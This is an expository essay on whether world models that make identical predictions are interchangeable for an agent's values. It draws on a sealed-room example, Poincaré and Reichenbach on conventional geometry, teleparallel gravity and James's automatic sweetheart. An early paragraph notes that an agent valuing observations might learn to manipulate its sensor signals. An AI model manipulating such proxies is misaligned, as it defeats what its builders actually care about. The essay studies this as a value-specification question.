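# Whether world models that make the same predictions are interchangeable for an agent's values

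## How two world models can agree on every prediction and differ on what matters

A world model is a description of what exists and how it changes. An agent, meaning a person, animal or machine that acts to bring something about, uses it to make predictions. Two world models can give the same probability to every observation and still disagree about what exists. An agent that only wants good predictions can use either model, but the choice may matter to an agent that wants something to be true of the world, because what it wants can appear in one model and have no counterpart in the other. Whether that agent can treat the models as interchangeable depends on whether they describe one world in two ways or two different worlds. Philosophers of science have argued over this question since Henri Poincaré wrote about geometry in the 1890s.

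Agents never directly observe most of what their world models describe. Someone looking at a tree sees light from its surface and infers the sap and the atoms. An unobserved part of a model is called a hidden state, or latent variable. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) uses a simple model that works in steps. At each step, the agent acts, and the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous hidden state. The new state then determines the probability of each observation. A utility function gives each possible state a number for how good it is, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the states' probabilities.

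Defining utility over observations would avoid the problem, because observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc considered this and found it unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and any signal that reaches its sensors is only a proxy for that, which the agent might learn to manipulate. Human values also seem to concern more than what a person observes. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values are about, gives the examples of caring whether a stranger one will never meet is happy and wanting people to be happy rather than merely look happy. But the essay acknowledges that such values can also depend on a hidden state that matches nothing in the world, for example when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

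Two world models are empirically equivalent when they give the same probabilities to all observations, whatever the agent does. De Haro (2020), in *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality*, compares two of the best-known philosophical definitions of the idea. For W. V. O. Quine, two theories are empirically equivalent if they imply the same observational sentences, including sentences about places and times that nobody can reach. Bas van Fraassen instead required that the observable parts of the structures they describe match. Theoretical equivalence is stronger because it requires the theories to describe the whole world in the same way, including the unobserved parts. The standard example of theories that are empirically but not theoretically equivalent comes from quantum mechanics. Weatherall (2018) explains in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* that physicists widely believe Bohmian mechanics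 and the textbook formulation make the same predictions, even though particles always have exact positions in the first and never do in the second.

### The sealed room

A simple example is an agent outside a sealed room with a hatch. At each step, the agent can send food through the hatch or keep it, and then hears either a click or silence. Nothing else ever comes out of the room, and the agent cannot open it.

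The agent starts with a *feeding model*, in which a person inside is fed if the agent sends food (utility 1) and hungry if it does not (utility 0). Clicks come with probability 1/2 either way. The *empty model* has a single state, no person, and the same click probability. In the *reversed model*, sending food leaves the person hungry and withholding it leaves them fed, perhaps because a mechanism behind the hatch takes away a better meal when food arrives. The mechanism does not affect the clicks, which still come with probability 1/2.

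| Model | State after sending food | State after keeping it | Chance of a click | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | fed (1) | hungry (0) | 1/2 | send |
| Empty | the only state | the only state | 1/2 | neither |
| Reversed | hungry (0) | fed (1) | 1/2 | keep |

The old utility function is not defined for the empty model's only state. Any utility we assign to that state is the same for both actions, so the agent is indifferent between them.

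Listening longer does not help the agent decide whether to send food. Suppose it gives probability *p* to the feeding model, *q* to the empty one and *r* to the reversed one. Sending food gains 1 in the feeding model, gains nothing in the empty one and loses 1 in the reversed one, so its expected advantage over keeping the food is *p* − *r*. Whether the agent hears a click or silence, Bayes' rule multiplies all three probabilities by 1/2 and then rescales them to sum to one, which returns *p*, *q* and *r*. The advantage therefore stays at *p* − *r*, and the decision depends entirely on what the agent believed before the first sound.

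Real rooms give evidence of what is happening inside, such as shouting or plates that come back empty. The example excludes all such evidence so that the hidden state affects value but never affects an observation.

### When merging models does no harm

An agent with limited memory has good reason to drop distinctions that never affect its predictions. Dropping all of them gives the minimal predictive model, which merges all pasts that lead to the same predictions. Dropping these distinctions is harmless only if the utility function gives the same value to everything that has the same predictions.

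In the feeding model, "fed" and "hungry" yield the same probabilities for every later sequence of clicks, whatever the agent does. But "fed" has utility 1 and "hungry" has utility 0, so the condition fails. An agent that wanted only to hear clicks would meet the condition and could use the empty model without loss.

For predictions to determine expected utility, any two probability distributions over hidden states that give the same predictions under every course of action must also have the same expected utility. Comparing single states is not enough. Suppose a box clicks once or not at all and then goes dead. It will certainly click in state A, certainly stay silent in state B, and click with probability 1/2 in state C. The three states give different predictions, so a utility function that assigns 1 to A and B and 0 to C never assigns different values to states with the same predictions.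 But a fifty-fifty gamble between A and B gives exactly the same predictions as C, even though the gamble is worth 1 and C is worth 0. An agent that kept only the predictions could not tell which of them it faced.

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a stricter test called bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it so that two states can be merged only if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving to each merged group of states. Because the test compares rewards, it keeps the two states of the feeding model separate if being fed counts as a reward, even if their clicks are identical.

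The condition for harmless merging applies between models as well as within one. An agent that meets it can switch between models that make the same predictions without deciding what exists. That question does have consequences for agents that fail the condition, including anyone who cares about the person in the room.

### Four strengths of agreement

"The models make the same predictions" can mean at least four things. Under the weaker meanings, the models can still differ in ways that more data or a good experiment would reveal.

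The weakest kind of agreement is on the data so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* notes that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and that each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others. A model in which the clicks stop for good at step 1,000 matches the feeding model until then. The entry distinguishes this transient underdetermination, where present evidence can't single out one theory, from permanent underdetermination, where even all possible evidence could not.

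Two models can also agree on everything a passive observer will ever see and still disagree about what would happen if the observer acted. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an imaginary drug. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with a certain symptom, and only patients with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom. Among people who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, while 40% would survive if no one did. A rival model in which the drug saves lives can reproduce all the passive observations, however many there are, and an agent that adopted it would kill people by giving them the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, in a precise mathematical sense, passive data almost never determine the effects of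 acting.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, found the gap in trained image classifiers. They trained the networks on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, and the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digit's shape on 26% of the edits. More pictures of the original kind would not have revealed this, because they never contain the combinations of shape and hue needed to detect it.

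Some formal work on translating concepts between models assumes only this second strength of agreement, and only for part of what the agents observe. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a run of numbers as rolls of one biased die, Bob models them with a large neural network, and their betting odds come out roughly equal. The exact assumption, given in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), is that both models give the same probability distribution over certain chosen observables, though they may differ about others. It does not cover what happens when Alice or Bob intervenes.

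The third strength of agreement is agreement on the results of all possible interventions, which is what "empirically equivalent" means here. Whether models agree this strongly depends on which interventions count as possible. The three models of the room do, but if the agent can open the door, their predictions differ. Khanzadeh and colleagues account for this dependence in their method, which keeps running experiments on which the surviving candidate models disagree and stops when no permitted experiment below a set cost can separate them. If the true system was among the candidates, every survivor then agrees with it on all permitted experiments below that cost. The method guarantees nothing about more expensive experiments. A claim that two models are empirically equivalent should come with a similar list of actions, which philosophical discussions often omit.

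Two models can agree on the results of every experiment and still disagree about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which a player guesses the toss of a fair coin. In one model, the player wins if the guess matches the coin. In the other, the player wins on heads, whatever the guess. Both models give either guess a 1/2 chance of winning, so no series of plays can tell them apart. But if the player has just won, the first model implies that the other guess would have lost, while the second implies that it would also have won.

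*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes a patient, Alice, who received a dose of 4 and reached a health score of 5. It gives two models that agree on the results of a randomized trial at every dose. One assumes that a patient who does worse than average at dose 4 would also do worse than average at dose 6, and the other assumes that such a patient would do better. At dose 6, Alice would have scored about 6.9 under the first model and about 12.6 under the second. No trial can show which model is right, because nobody can give Alice both doses in the same circumstances. The statistician Philip Dawid called such counterfactual claims "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to stop at interventions. De Lara answers that harm, credit and fairness all have definitions that depend on these claims. An agent whose utility function counts harm may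 therefore rank its options differently under two models that match on every experiment.

Even this last kind of agreement, if it covers only observations, doesn't settle what is happening in the room. Suppose that in all three models the clicks are determined by a coin flip that the food doesn't affect. Then the models also agree about what the agent would have heard had it acted otherwise, but they still disagree about who is hungry.

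### Three answers

In physics, a duality is an exact mapping between the solutions of two theories that match in everything observable yet appear to differ over matters as basic as the number of dimensions of space. *Duality and ontology* (Le Bihan and Read, 2018) surveys ways to interpret dualities, three of which also apply to agents with values.

One answer is that the models describe a single world in different words. A difference in vocabulary does not refute this answer, because equivalent theories can appear to posit different entities, a puzzle LeBrun (2025) addresses in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*. But the agent cannot act on this answer until someone specifies how the descriptions correspond. Le Bihan and Read describe a "common core" approach, which takes only the structure shared by the theories to represent the world. The three models of the room have the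 fair clicks in common but not a person, so on this approach the agent should be indifferent. Another approach is to translate one model into the other. Without the words "fed" and "hungry", the feeding and reversed models have the same form, in which sending food leads to one state and keeping it leads to the other. The agent could then read "hungry" in the reversed model as an odd name for being fed, and continue sending food.

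Another answer is that the models describe different worlds, so the agent needs reasons beyond prediction to choose between them. The two most natural reasons conflict, since simplicity favours the empty model and what the agent knows about food and people outside the room favours the feeding model. The agent also needs some account of why either reason should lead to the truth. Le Bihan and Read doubt that simplicity does. They treat Occam's razor, the advice not to posit more than one needs, as mainly a practical rule about which theories are convenient to work with. An agent that adopts the empty model because it is convenient loses its reason to feed anybody.

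Another possibility is that the models describe different worlds and no evidence or argument can show which is right. Van Fraassen's advice in such a position is to believe what a theory implies about observable things and stay agnostic about the rest. A forecaster loses nothing by following this advice. But the agent outside the room still has to do something with the food, and its choice depends on whether *p* is larger than *r*. If so, no evidence or argument can support a value for either number.

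## Poincaré and Reichenbach on geometry as a choice of description, 1891 to 1928

Geometry provides the best-known case for saying that two models describe the same world in different words. Euclid's geometry was the only one until the nineteenth century, when Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai worked out a geometry without Euclid's axiom that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a given point. In Lobachevsky's geometry there are many such parallels, and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. This raised the question of which geometry is true of physical space. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré answered in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that the question has no meaning. The chapter containing this answer first appeared as an article in 1891.

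Poincaré supported the answer with a dictionary that translates Lobachevsky's terms into Euclid's. "Space" becomes the part of ordinary space above a chosen plane, "line" becomes a circle that meets the plane at right angles, and "distance" becomes the logarithm of a certain ratio. The dictionary turns every theorem of Lobachevsky's into a theorem about circles in Euclid's geometry. A contradiction in Lobachevsky's geometry would therefore produce one in Euclid's, so Lobachevsky's geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. Poincaré then described an imaginary world to show that both geometries could fit the same physical world.

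### The heated disc

Poincaré's imaginary world fills a large sphere of radius *R*, but a disc through its centre is enough to show how it works. The temperature at distance *r* from the centre is proportional to *R*² − *r*², so it is highest at the centre and reaches absolute zero at the edge. The length of every body is proportional to its temperature, and a moving body immediately takes on the temperature of its surroundings. A ruler that is 1 unit long at the centre is therefore 1 − *r*²/*R*² units long at distance *r*. The inhabitants don't notice this because they shrink along with their rulers. Their steps get shorter as they walk outward, so they never reach the edge.

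Along a short stretch *dr*, the ruler fits *dr*/(1 − *r*²/*R*²) times. Adding these counts from the centre to *r* gives *R*·artanh(*r*/*R*), which grows without limit as *r* approaches *R*. The inhabitants can also measure a circle's circumference with rulers and divide it by the measured diameter.

| Distance from the centre | Rulers from the centre | Rulers around the circle | Circumference divided by diameter |
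|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*R* | 0.549*R* | 4.19*R* | 3.81 |
| 0.9*R* | 1.472*R* | 29.8*R* | 10.1 |
| 0.99*R* | 2.647*R* | 313*R* | 59.1 |

In Euclid's geometry, the last column would always be π, about 3.14. The inhabitants get larger and larger numbers, exactly as Lobachevsky's geometry predicts.

Poincaré also made light bend, because straight rays could have revealed that the rulers shrink. Light travels through a medium whose refractive index is inversely proportional to *R*² − *r*², which slows it near the edge by the same factor that shrinks the rulers. Light takes the quickest path between two points, and in this medium that path is also the one that needs the fewest rulers, so surveyors find the same straight lines whether they sight along light rays or lay rulers.

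The inhabitants can say that space is curved and their rulers keep the same length, or that space is flat and heat distorts their rulers and bends their light. Every measurement is the same under both descriptions.

### Two roads

Suppose an agent in the disc wants to build the longest road it can and has two options. The inner road runs from the centre to 0.5*R*, and the outer road runs from 0.9*R* to 0.99*R*. Under the curved description, the inner road is 0.549*R* long and the outer road about 1.17*R*, so the agent builds the outer one. Under the flat description, the lengths are 0.5*R* and 0.09*R*, so it builds the inner one.

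An agent that values ruler counts doesn't have this problem. It may want the road that takes the most paving stones or the most steps to walk, and in both descriptions this is the outer road. Only an agent that values "true length", meaning something beyond what rulers measure, has the problem. A conventionalist, who regards the choice between the two descriptions as a choice of language, would say that this agent's value was never well defined. Poincaré compared asking whether Euclid's geometry is true to asking whether the metric system is true and the old weights and measures false. He thought one geometry "can only be more convenient" than another.

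The comparison with units also suggests how an agent can keep the same value when it changes descriptions. An agent that wants a road 1,000 metres long and starts measuring in toises, an old French unit of about 1.95 metres, has to change the number in its goal. If it keeps the number, it will build a road almost twice as long as it wanted. In the disc, an agent that switches from the curved description to the flat one has to replace "length" with "length divided by 1 − *r*²/*R*², added up along the road", and it then still prefers the outer road.

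Poincaré remarked that his dictionary was only one of several that would work. Suppose heat affects nothing except size and light, so that nobody can feel the cold. Measurements are then the same around every point, and inhabitants who adopt the flat description can put the hot centre anywhere. If they put it at one end of the inner road, the road has a flat length of 0.5*R*. If they put it so that this end is 0.9*R* from the centre and the road leads straight outward, the other end is at about 0.966*R* and the flat length is 0.066*R*. The ruler count is 0.549*R* either way. A utility function therefore has a definite translation only if it gives the same answer under every dictionary that fits the measurements. Ruler counts meet this condition, but flat length and distance from the hot centre do not.

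### Universal forces and coordinative definitions

Real heat would be detectable, because it expands some materials more than others. Poincaré considered a version of his sphere in which some bodies expand and others hardly do. Measurements with one kind of ruler would then support Lobachevsky's geometry, and measurements with the other kind would support Euclid's. He concluded that we can learn from experiments only how bodies relate to one another, not how they relate to space.

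The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this into a general theory in a 1928 book, translated into English as *The Philosophy of Space & Time* (Reichenbach, 1958). He imagines a huge glass plane with a hemispherical hump in the middle and a flat, opaque plane beneath it. Light from above casts the shadow of everything on the glass onto the lower plane. People living on the glass discover the hump by measuring. On the lower plane, a mysterious force stretches or shrinks every object to match the shadows of objects on the glass, so the people living there get the same measurements and conclude that their surface has a hump too. Reichenbach then asks what justifies calling one surface humped and the other flat.

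If the force were heat, the people below could detect it by comparing copper rods with wooden ones. Reichenbach called a force "universal" if it affects all materials in the same way and no wall can keep it out. Such a force would show up only as a departure from the expected geometry, which the people below could notice only if they already knew the geometry.

In Reichenbach's view, the question about the two surfaces is incomplete because it doesn't specify what "equal in length" means. That requires coordinative definitions, which tie concepts to real things instead of to other concepts. One such definition picks a particular rod as the unit of length. A second is needed to compare distant lengths, because someone has to carry the rod from one to the other, and no measurement can show whether it kept its length on the way. We have to stipulate whether it did. Once both definitions are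 fixed, measurement determines the geometry.

Definitions cannot change some facts. Giovanelli notes in *'Geometrization of Physics' Vs. 'Physicalization of Geometry'* that Reichenbach emphasised one of them, the agreement of all measuring instruments on the same geometry. Reichenbach thought this agreement needed a cause even if nobody used a force to explain why the geometry was not Euclid's, and he regarded gravity as that cause.

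Reichenbach's boldest claim, which he called theorem θ, was that whatever geometry our instruments show, we can suppose that the actual geometry is any other we like and that a universal force distorts the instruments. If he was right, an agent that values true length could make almost any road the longest by choosing a different description, without changing the road itself. Mulder (2026), in *Conventionalism in general relativity?*, points out that Reichenbach gave no proof. Reichenbach extrapolated from Poincaré's translations, which cover only three geometries, each with the same curvature everywhere.

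### When a suitable force exists

In *The Geometry of Conventionality*, Weatherall and Manchak (2013) asked whether the force Reichenbach needed could be a force in the ordinary sense. They required it to be proportional to the acceleration it causes and to depend on a particle's velocity as an electromagnetic force does. Reichenbach's own force, which he defined as the difference between the two geometries' rules for measuring distance, fails this test. Weatherall and Manchak constructed a case in which the two rules coincide along a particle's path, so the force there is zero, yet the particle accelerates according to the new geometry.

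They found that a different force can compensate for a change of geometry in Newton's physics. Newtonian rulers and clocks don't determine which motions count as unaccelerated. Each way of deciding this that fits the rulers and clocks and has no torsion (a kind of twisting explained below) has exactly one force field that reproduces the paths of all bodies. For example, we can describe a falling apple as accelerating because gravity pulls it through flat spacetime, or as moving freely through curved spacetime. An agent that cares only about where the apple lands can use either description.

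In relativity, lengths and durations do determine which motions are unaccelerated, again if there is no torsion, so changing the unaccelerated motions means changing lengths and durations too. Weatherall and Manchak considered new geometries that rescale both by a factor that varies from place to place, without changing which events can influence which others. They proved that no ordinary force field can compensate for the change.

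Suppose, for example, that the factor varies only from west to east, and three particles pass through the same point, one at rest and the others moving north at 0.5 and 0.8 times the speed of light. Keeping them on their old paths in the new geometry requires the same sideways force on all three. But the force from an ordinary field is linear in a particle's four-velocity, its velocity through space and time together. The four-velocity of the particle moving at 0.5 times the speed of light is 0.433 times the sum of the other two. If the field exerts one unit of force on the particle at rest and one unit on the fastest particle, it exerts only 0.866 units on the slower moving particle, not the one unit required.

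This result does not rule out conventionalism entirely, because a more complicated field, in which velocity enters twice, can always compensate for a change of geometry. Weatherall and Manchak accept this and present their theorem as showing how much a conventionalist must posit, since anyone willing to posit enough can be a conventionalist about anything. Patrick Dürr and Yemima Ben-Menahem objected in 2022 that the proof depends on several restrictions that a conventionalist could reject. Mulder answers that it matters which claim the conventionalist wants to save. Lifting the restrictions on which geometries count only adds more geometries, and theorem θ, which covers every geometry, stays false because the original counterexamples remain. To rescue it, a conventionalist has to give up the ordinary notion of force, which Mulder thinks Reichenbach would probably have done. *Spacetime Conventionalism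 Revisited* (2023) gives up that notion and uses universal "effects" instead.

A weaker claim, that every geometry in relativity has at least one rival, remains open even for ordinary forces. For an agent that values true length, the two claims differ only in how many answers they allow. Theorem θ would let the agent choose almost any answer it wanted, while a single rival would give it two to choose from.

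### Curvature or torsion

In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and a falling body follows the straightest available path. In a rival theory, teleparallel gravity, spacetime is flat but has torsion, and gravity pushes the body off the straightest path. Mulder and Read (2025), in *Is spacetime curved?*, explain torsion by imagining two messengers who set off at right angles to each other. Each walks a fixed distance, then turns and walks the same distance parallel to the other's original direction. They meet if the space is flat and has no torsion, but generally don't if it has torsion. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023) describes another rival, also set in flat spacetime, in which gravity comes from "non-metricity", a mismatch between the rule for measuring lengths and the rule for carrying directions from place to place.

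General relativity and teleparallel gravity have matching equations of motion because the formulas from which physicists derive them differ only by a term that affects the boundary of a region. Mulder and Read note that this term may still matter for predictions about isolated systems. *On Gauge Gravity's 'Hypermomentum Challenge' to the Geometric Trinity* (2026) describes a separate challenge to the match from another approach, gauge gravity. Weatherall and Manchak's theorem does not apply to the torsion theory because torsion is not a force in their sense. Mulder explains that torsion acts through a field of the more complicated kind.

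Philosophers disagree about whether the two theories are equivalent. Eleanor Knox argued in 2011 that teleparallel gravity is general relativity in another form, because bodies in both follow the same paths and clocks and rulers measure the same durations and distances. Weatherall and Meskhidze (2024) reply in *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* that the theories are not equivalent because teleparallel gravity has more structure. A given set of distances and durations fits exactly one model of general relativity but many models of teleparallel gravity, which differ in their torsion. If we ignore the differences between those models, we are left with general relativity.

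Mulder and Read think the choice between the theories is still open. They reply to Knox that one can also rewrite the quantities of general relativity in teleparallel terms, so either theory could be called the other in disguise. Physicists routinely treat a theory's surplus variables as unphysical, but Mulder and Read argue that even after removing them here, one would still have to translate torsion into curvature. Neither curvature nor torsion is straightforwardly measurable, so they conclude that the teleparallel theory threatens the claim that spacetime is really curved.

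The choice between these two theories matters to very few agents. Both give the same account of how long a person lives, how far they travel and whom they meet, so a utility function that depends on such things carries over unchanged. The choice would matter only to an agent that cared about something like whether a falling body is moving freely.

Weatherall and Meskhidze's result also implies that an agent can always carry its values over from general relativity to teleparallel gravity, by giving each new model the value of the old model with the same distances and durations. An agent moving the other way can do this only if it already gave equal value to all teleparallel models that share their distances and durations. If it cared about the differences between those models, it could not carry that concern over, because general relativity has nothing that corresponds to them.

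### Is the force an unneeded posit?

Realists about geometry accept that the conventionalist's alternatives fit the evidence but object to what those alternatives add. Clark Glymour observed in 1977 that gravity in Newton's flat spacetime is a universal force of Reichenbach's kind. He argued that the curved version of Newton's theory is better confirmed because it makes the same predictions and posits strictly less. Hilary Putnam and Michael Friedman made related objections to forces posited only to compensate for a choice of geometry.

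In the heated disc, this reasoning favours the curved description, because the flat one needs a hot centre that no inhabitant can locate, while the curved one has no special point. Poincaré also appealed to simplicity but reached the opposite conclusion, because he thought Euclid's geometry was simplest in itself, as a first-degree polynomial is simpler than a second-degree one. He was comparing geometries on their own, while Glymour compares whole theories, including their forces. Poincaré predicted that if measurements of distant stars ever conflicted with Euclid, everyone would prefer to change the laws of optics. Einstein changed the geometry instead when he published general relativity in 1915. Poincaré was wrong about what physicists would find convenient, but a conventionalist can accept that and still deny that convenience is a sign of truth.

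An agent in the disc can decide which road to build without settling the dispute between realists and conventionalists. A realist who rejects the idea that heat distorts the rulers concludes that length is what rulers measure, and a conventionalist can adopt the same standard by definition. An agent that uses this standard for either reason builds the outer road.

### From the disc to the sealed room

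Conventionalism about geometry allows an agent to translate its values with a dictionary, but not to drop whatever it cannot observe. The flat description of the disc still has a counterpart for every road and every inhabitant, including those that nobody ever visits. But in the sealed room, a translation from the feeding model to the empty model would have to send both "fed" and "hungry" to the same state, so the agent could not translate back.

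Glymour's preference for positing less does not justify choosing the empty model. The things that realists remove from geometry, such as the position of the hot centre, make no difference to how bodies are related to one another, whereas the empty model removes a body, the person. Poincaré limited convention to the relations between bodies and space. Whether someone in the room has eaten is not such a relation, so his argument gives the agent no reason to stop sending food.

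A dictionary that swaps "fed" and "hungry" translates between the feeding and reversed models. Reichenbach's coordinative definitions help to show when an agent may use it. If the agent had only ever applied the two words to the unseen states of this room, swapping them would be like converting metres to toises. But people learn the word "hungry" from those who have gone without food, and the word has that sense in the reversed model. If the agent keeps this ordinary meaning, the two models contradict each other about whether a person has eaten, and the dictionary doesn't help the agent decide which to believe.

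## James and Reichenbach on values that reach past observation, 1898 to 1938

An agent that gives the word "hungry" its ordinary meaning cannot treat the feeding and reversed models as equivalent. But this assumes that "the person in the room is hungry" means something even though nobody outside can ever check it. Pragmatism, which the American philosopher William James made famous, casts doubt on this assumption. A pragmatist looks for the meaning of an idea in the difference it makes to experience, so two models that lead to the same experiences forever seem to mean the same thing. James himself found a case that did not fit this view. Reichenbach, who had used universal forces to make geometry partly a matter of definition, argued forty years after James first came across the case that statements about unobserved things mean more than any statements about experience.

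### The automatic sweetheart

James asked what difference it makes whether God or matter produced the world, both in an 1898 lecture in California and in *Some Metaphysical Problems Pragmatically Considered* (James, 1907), a chapter of *Pragmatism*. He imagined that the world ends at this moment and that a theist and a materialist explain its whole history equally well. Nobody would have another experience, so the two theories could not differ in what they lead anyone to expect. James concluded that in that case they mean exactly the same thing. He compared the world to a finished play, which is equally good whether a genius or a hack wrote it.

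James thought the question mattered because the real world has a future. Scientists of his day predicted that the sun would fade and that everything people valued would disappear without a trace, whereas a God could preserve it or recreate it elsewhere. He added that if matter's own laws led the world ever closer to perfection, matter would do everything a God does, and a God would be unnecessary.

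The Catholic doctrine of the Eucharist, which James discussed in the same lecture, fits this view badly. According to the doctrine, bread becomes the body of Christ while all its observable properties stay the same. James granted that this makes "a tremendous difference" to believers, but he thought only people who already accepted the doctrine on other grounds would take the example seriously.

James was more troubled by another case, an "automatic sweetheart", a soulless body "absolutely indistinguishable from a spiritually animated maiden" that laughs, talks, blushes and nurses its lover just as a conscious woman would. In a note to *The Meaning of Truth* (James, 1909), he wrote that he had noticed this flaw in his argument as soon as he had given the 1898 lecture. The lover's experiences are the same either way, and this does not depend on the world ending. Yet James was sure that nobody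 would regard the automaton as a full equivalent.

James explained that people crave "inward sympathy and recognition" and value kind treatment mainly as a sign of the consciousness behind it. He thought the same of God. Even if matter did every outward thing that God does, most people would still want someone who recognises them inwardly and judges them with sympathy. This undercuts his remark about matter that leads the world to perfection, since such matter would recognise nobody. But James never withdrew the original passage, and he reprinted it unaltered in 1907 because he thought the flaw did not spoil it as an illustration.

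James wrote that believing one's sweetheart to be an automaton "would not work", because the belief would leave the lover's craving unsatisfied. But a lover who mistook an automaton for a conscious woman would feel just as satisfied as one who was right. The two cases are equally good if the lover's utility function depends only on feeling loved, but being mistaken is worse if the function depends on being loved, even though the lover never finds out.

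The philosopher G. F. Stout had made a similar point against another pragmatist in 1907. Stout argued that if I believe in another man's headache only because the belief is useful to me, my concern for him is disguised self-interest. James replied that what satisfies me is the belief in a headache the other man really has. He also insisted that a satisfying belief is false if the thing it is about does not exist. This reply allows a person to value the other man's relief itself, but it does not explain how anyone could tell whether the headache is there.

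James remarked that God is "for most men the truer hypothesis" because disbelief disappoints them. This is a poor guide for an agent choosing between models, since an agent outside the sealed room may find it most comforting to believe that nobody is inside. James also wanted beliefs to be consistent with one another, but this does not rule out the model in which the room is empty, which is consistent with every click. An agent that wants the person to be fed needs to base its beliefs about the room on something other than what it would like to be true.

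### Shadows in a cube

In *Experience and Prediction* (Reichenbach, 1938), Reichenbach looked for such a reason in probability. He regarded the book as his refutation of logical positivism, according to *Ornithology in a Cubical World* (Salmon, 1999). The positivists he had in mind held that a statement has meaning only if observation can settle whether it is true, and that two statements mean the same if the same observations would settle both in the same way.

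Reichenbach thought that observation never settles whether a statement about physical things is true. Even "there is a table" implies predictions, for example that a book placed on it will not fall, and any prediction can fail. He therefore replaced truth with "weight", his word for degree of probability. In his theory, a statement has meaning if evidence can give it a weight, and two statements have the same meaning if they get the same weight on every possible set of observations.

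The second chapter of Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction*, "Impressions and the External World", contrasts two relations, which he called reduction and projection. A brick wall reduces to its bricks. We can restate any claim about the wall as a claim about bricks and their arrangement, and the wall cannot exist without bricks. The relation between birds and their shadows is projection. Someone who sees only the shadows can infer where the birds are, but only with probability, because birds can fly without casting shadows and other things can cast similar ones. An agent that wants a wall three metres high therefore loses nothing by restating its goal in terms of bricks, but one that wants birds to live cannot restate its goal in terms of shadows, because the shadows might continue after the birds were dead.

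A positivist could object that we know about birds only because we sometimes see them directly, whereas we never directly observe anything beyond our own experiences. Reichenbach answered with a thought experiment in which all of humanity lives in a huge cube with walls of translucent white cloth. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. A friendly ghost has set up mirrors that cast a second set of shadows on one of the side walls. Repulsive forces keep people away from the cloth, so nobody can make a hole in it.

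At first, people think that nothing exists outside the cube and that dark spots run about on its walls. Then a man Reichenbach calls Copernicus studies the spots through a telescope. Most spots on the ceiling have a similarly shaped partner on the side wall. When one wags its tail, its partner does too, and when one loses its tail in a fight, so does the other at the same moment. Copernicus concludes that each pair has a single cause outside the cube, and he calls these causes birds.

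The positivists in the cube reply that Copernicus inferred everything he knows about birds from the spots, so "bird" is only another way of talking about a pair of spots. The two ways of talking would differ if someone could pass through the ceiling and look, but a law of nature prevents that.

Reichenbach first points out that if there are only spots, their matching movements are coincidences, and such a large number of coincidences is very improbable. The positivist then repairs the theory by adding a law of nature under which whatever happens to one spot of a pair causes the same thing to happen to the other. The matches are no longer coincidences, and the repaired theory will always predict the same shadows as the theory that there are birds.

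Reichenbach argued that the two theories still deserve different probabilities. Wherever a physicist in the cube has been able to investigate dark spots that change together like this, both were shadows cast by a third body. A third body is therefore highly probable in this case too. Reichenbach found it "very remarkable" that the facts inside the cube can give two theories different weights even though they agree about every future fact there.

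He also denied that the statement about birds means only that we would see birds if we got through the ceiling. Someone who got through might be looking at images formed where light from the spots met in the air. Seeing the birds would make Copernicus's theory more probable, as studying their shadows did, but not certain.

### Where the difference in probability comes from

Suppose each spot wags its tail one-tenth of the time. If the spots in a pair are unconnected, then when one wags, its partner will be wagging only one-tenth of the time. If one bird casts both shadows, or if a law couples them, the partner will always be wagging too. Copernicus starts with the probabilities in the second column below and checks five separate wags, and the partner matches each time.

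| Theory | Before | After five matches |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected spots | 90% | less than 0.01% |
| Birds | 9% | 90% |
| Coupled spots | 1% | 10% |

The matches all but eliminate coincidence. But birds were nine times as probable as coupled spots before the first match, and they still are after the fifth. More matches would not change that ratio. So in Reichenbach's argument, the shadows are evidence against coincidence, but only Copernicus's prior beliefs count against the theory of coupled spots.

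Neuber (2021), in *Reichenbach*, reports that Elliott Sober drew attention to this in 2011. Sober restated the first part as a comparison between how probable the observed matches are if the spots have a common cause and how probable they are if the spots are unconnected. He was more sceptical of the general principle that such matches have a common cause, because it needs probabilities for common causes, and the matches do not provide them.

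Reichenbach had particular trouble supplying such probabilities because he defined probability as the frequency of an event in a series of cases. In a review of the book, Ernest Nagel objected that universes are "not so plentiful as blackberries", so nobody can count how many contain an external world. He later asked which frequencies inside the cube anyone could use to infer what is outside it. Herbert Feigl made a similar objection in 1950. He accepted inferences from one thing to another within a realist picture of the world but doubted that we can assign a probability to the whole picture.

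These objections are stronger against Reichenbach's conclusion about the external world than against his conclusion about the birds. Copernicus can examine lamps, bodies and shadows inside the cube to find out how often paired shadows have one cause, but nobody can examine a sample of human experiences and count how many have causes outside experience.

The sealed room is like the cube in this respect. What the agent knows about food and people elsewhere makes the feeding model more probable than the reversed one. The clicks never change those probabilities, so the agent should send the food. This reasoning assumes that a room the agent can never open resembles the places it has seen.

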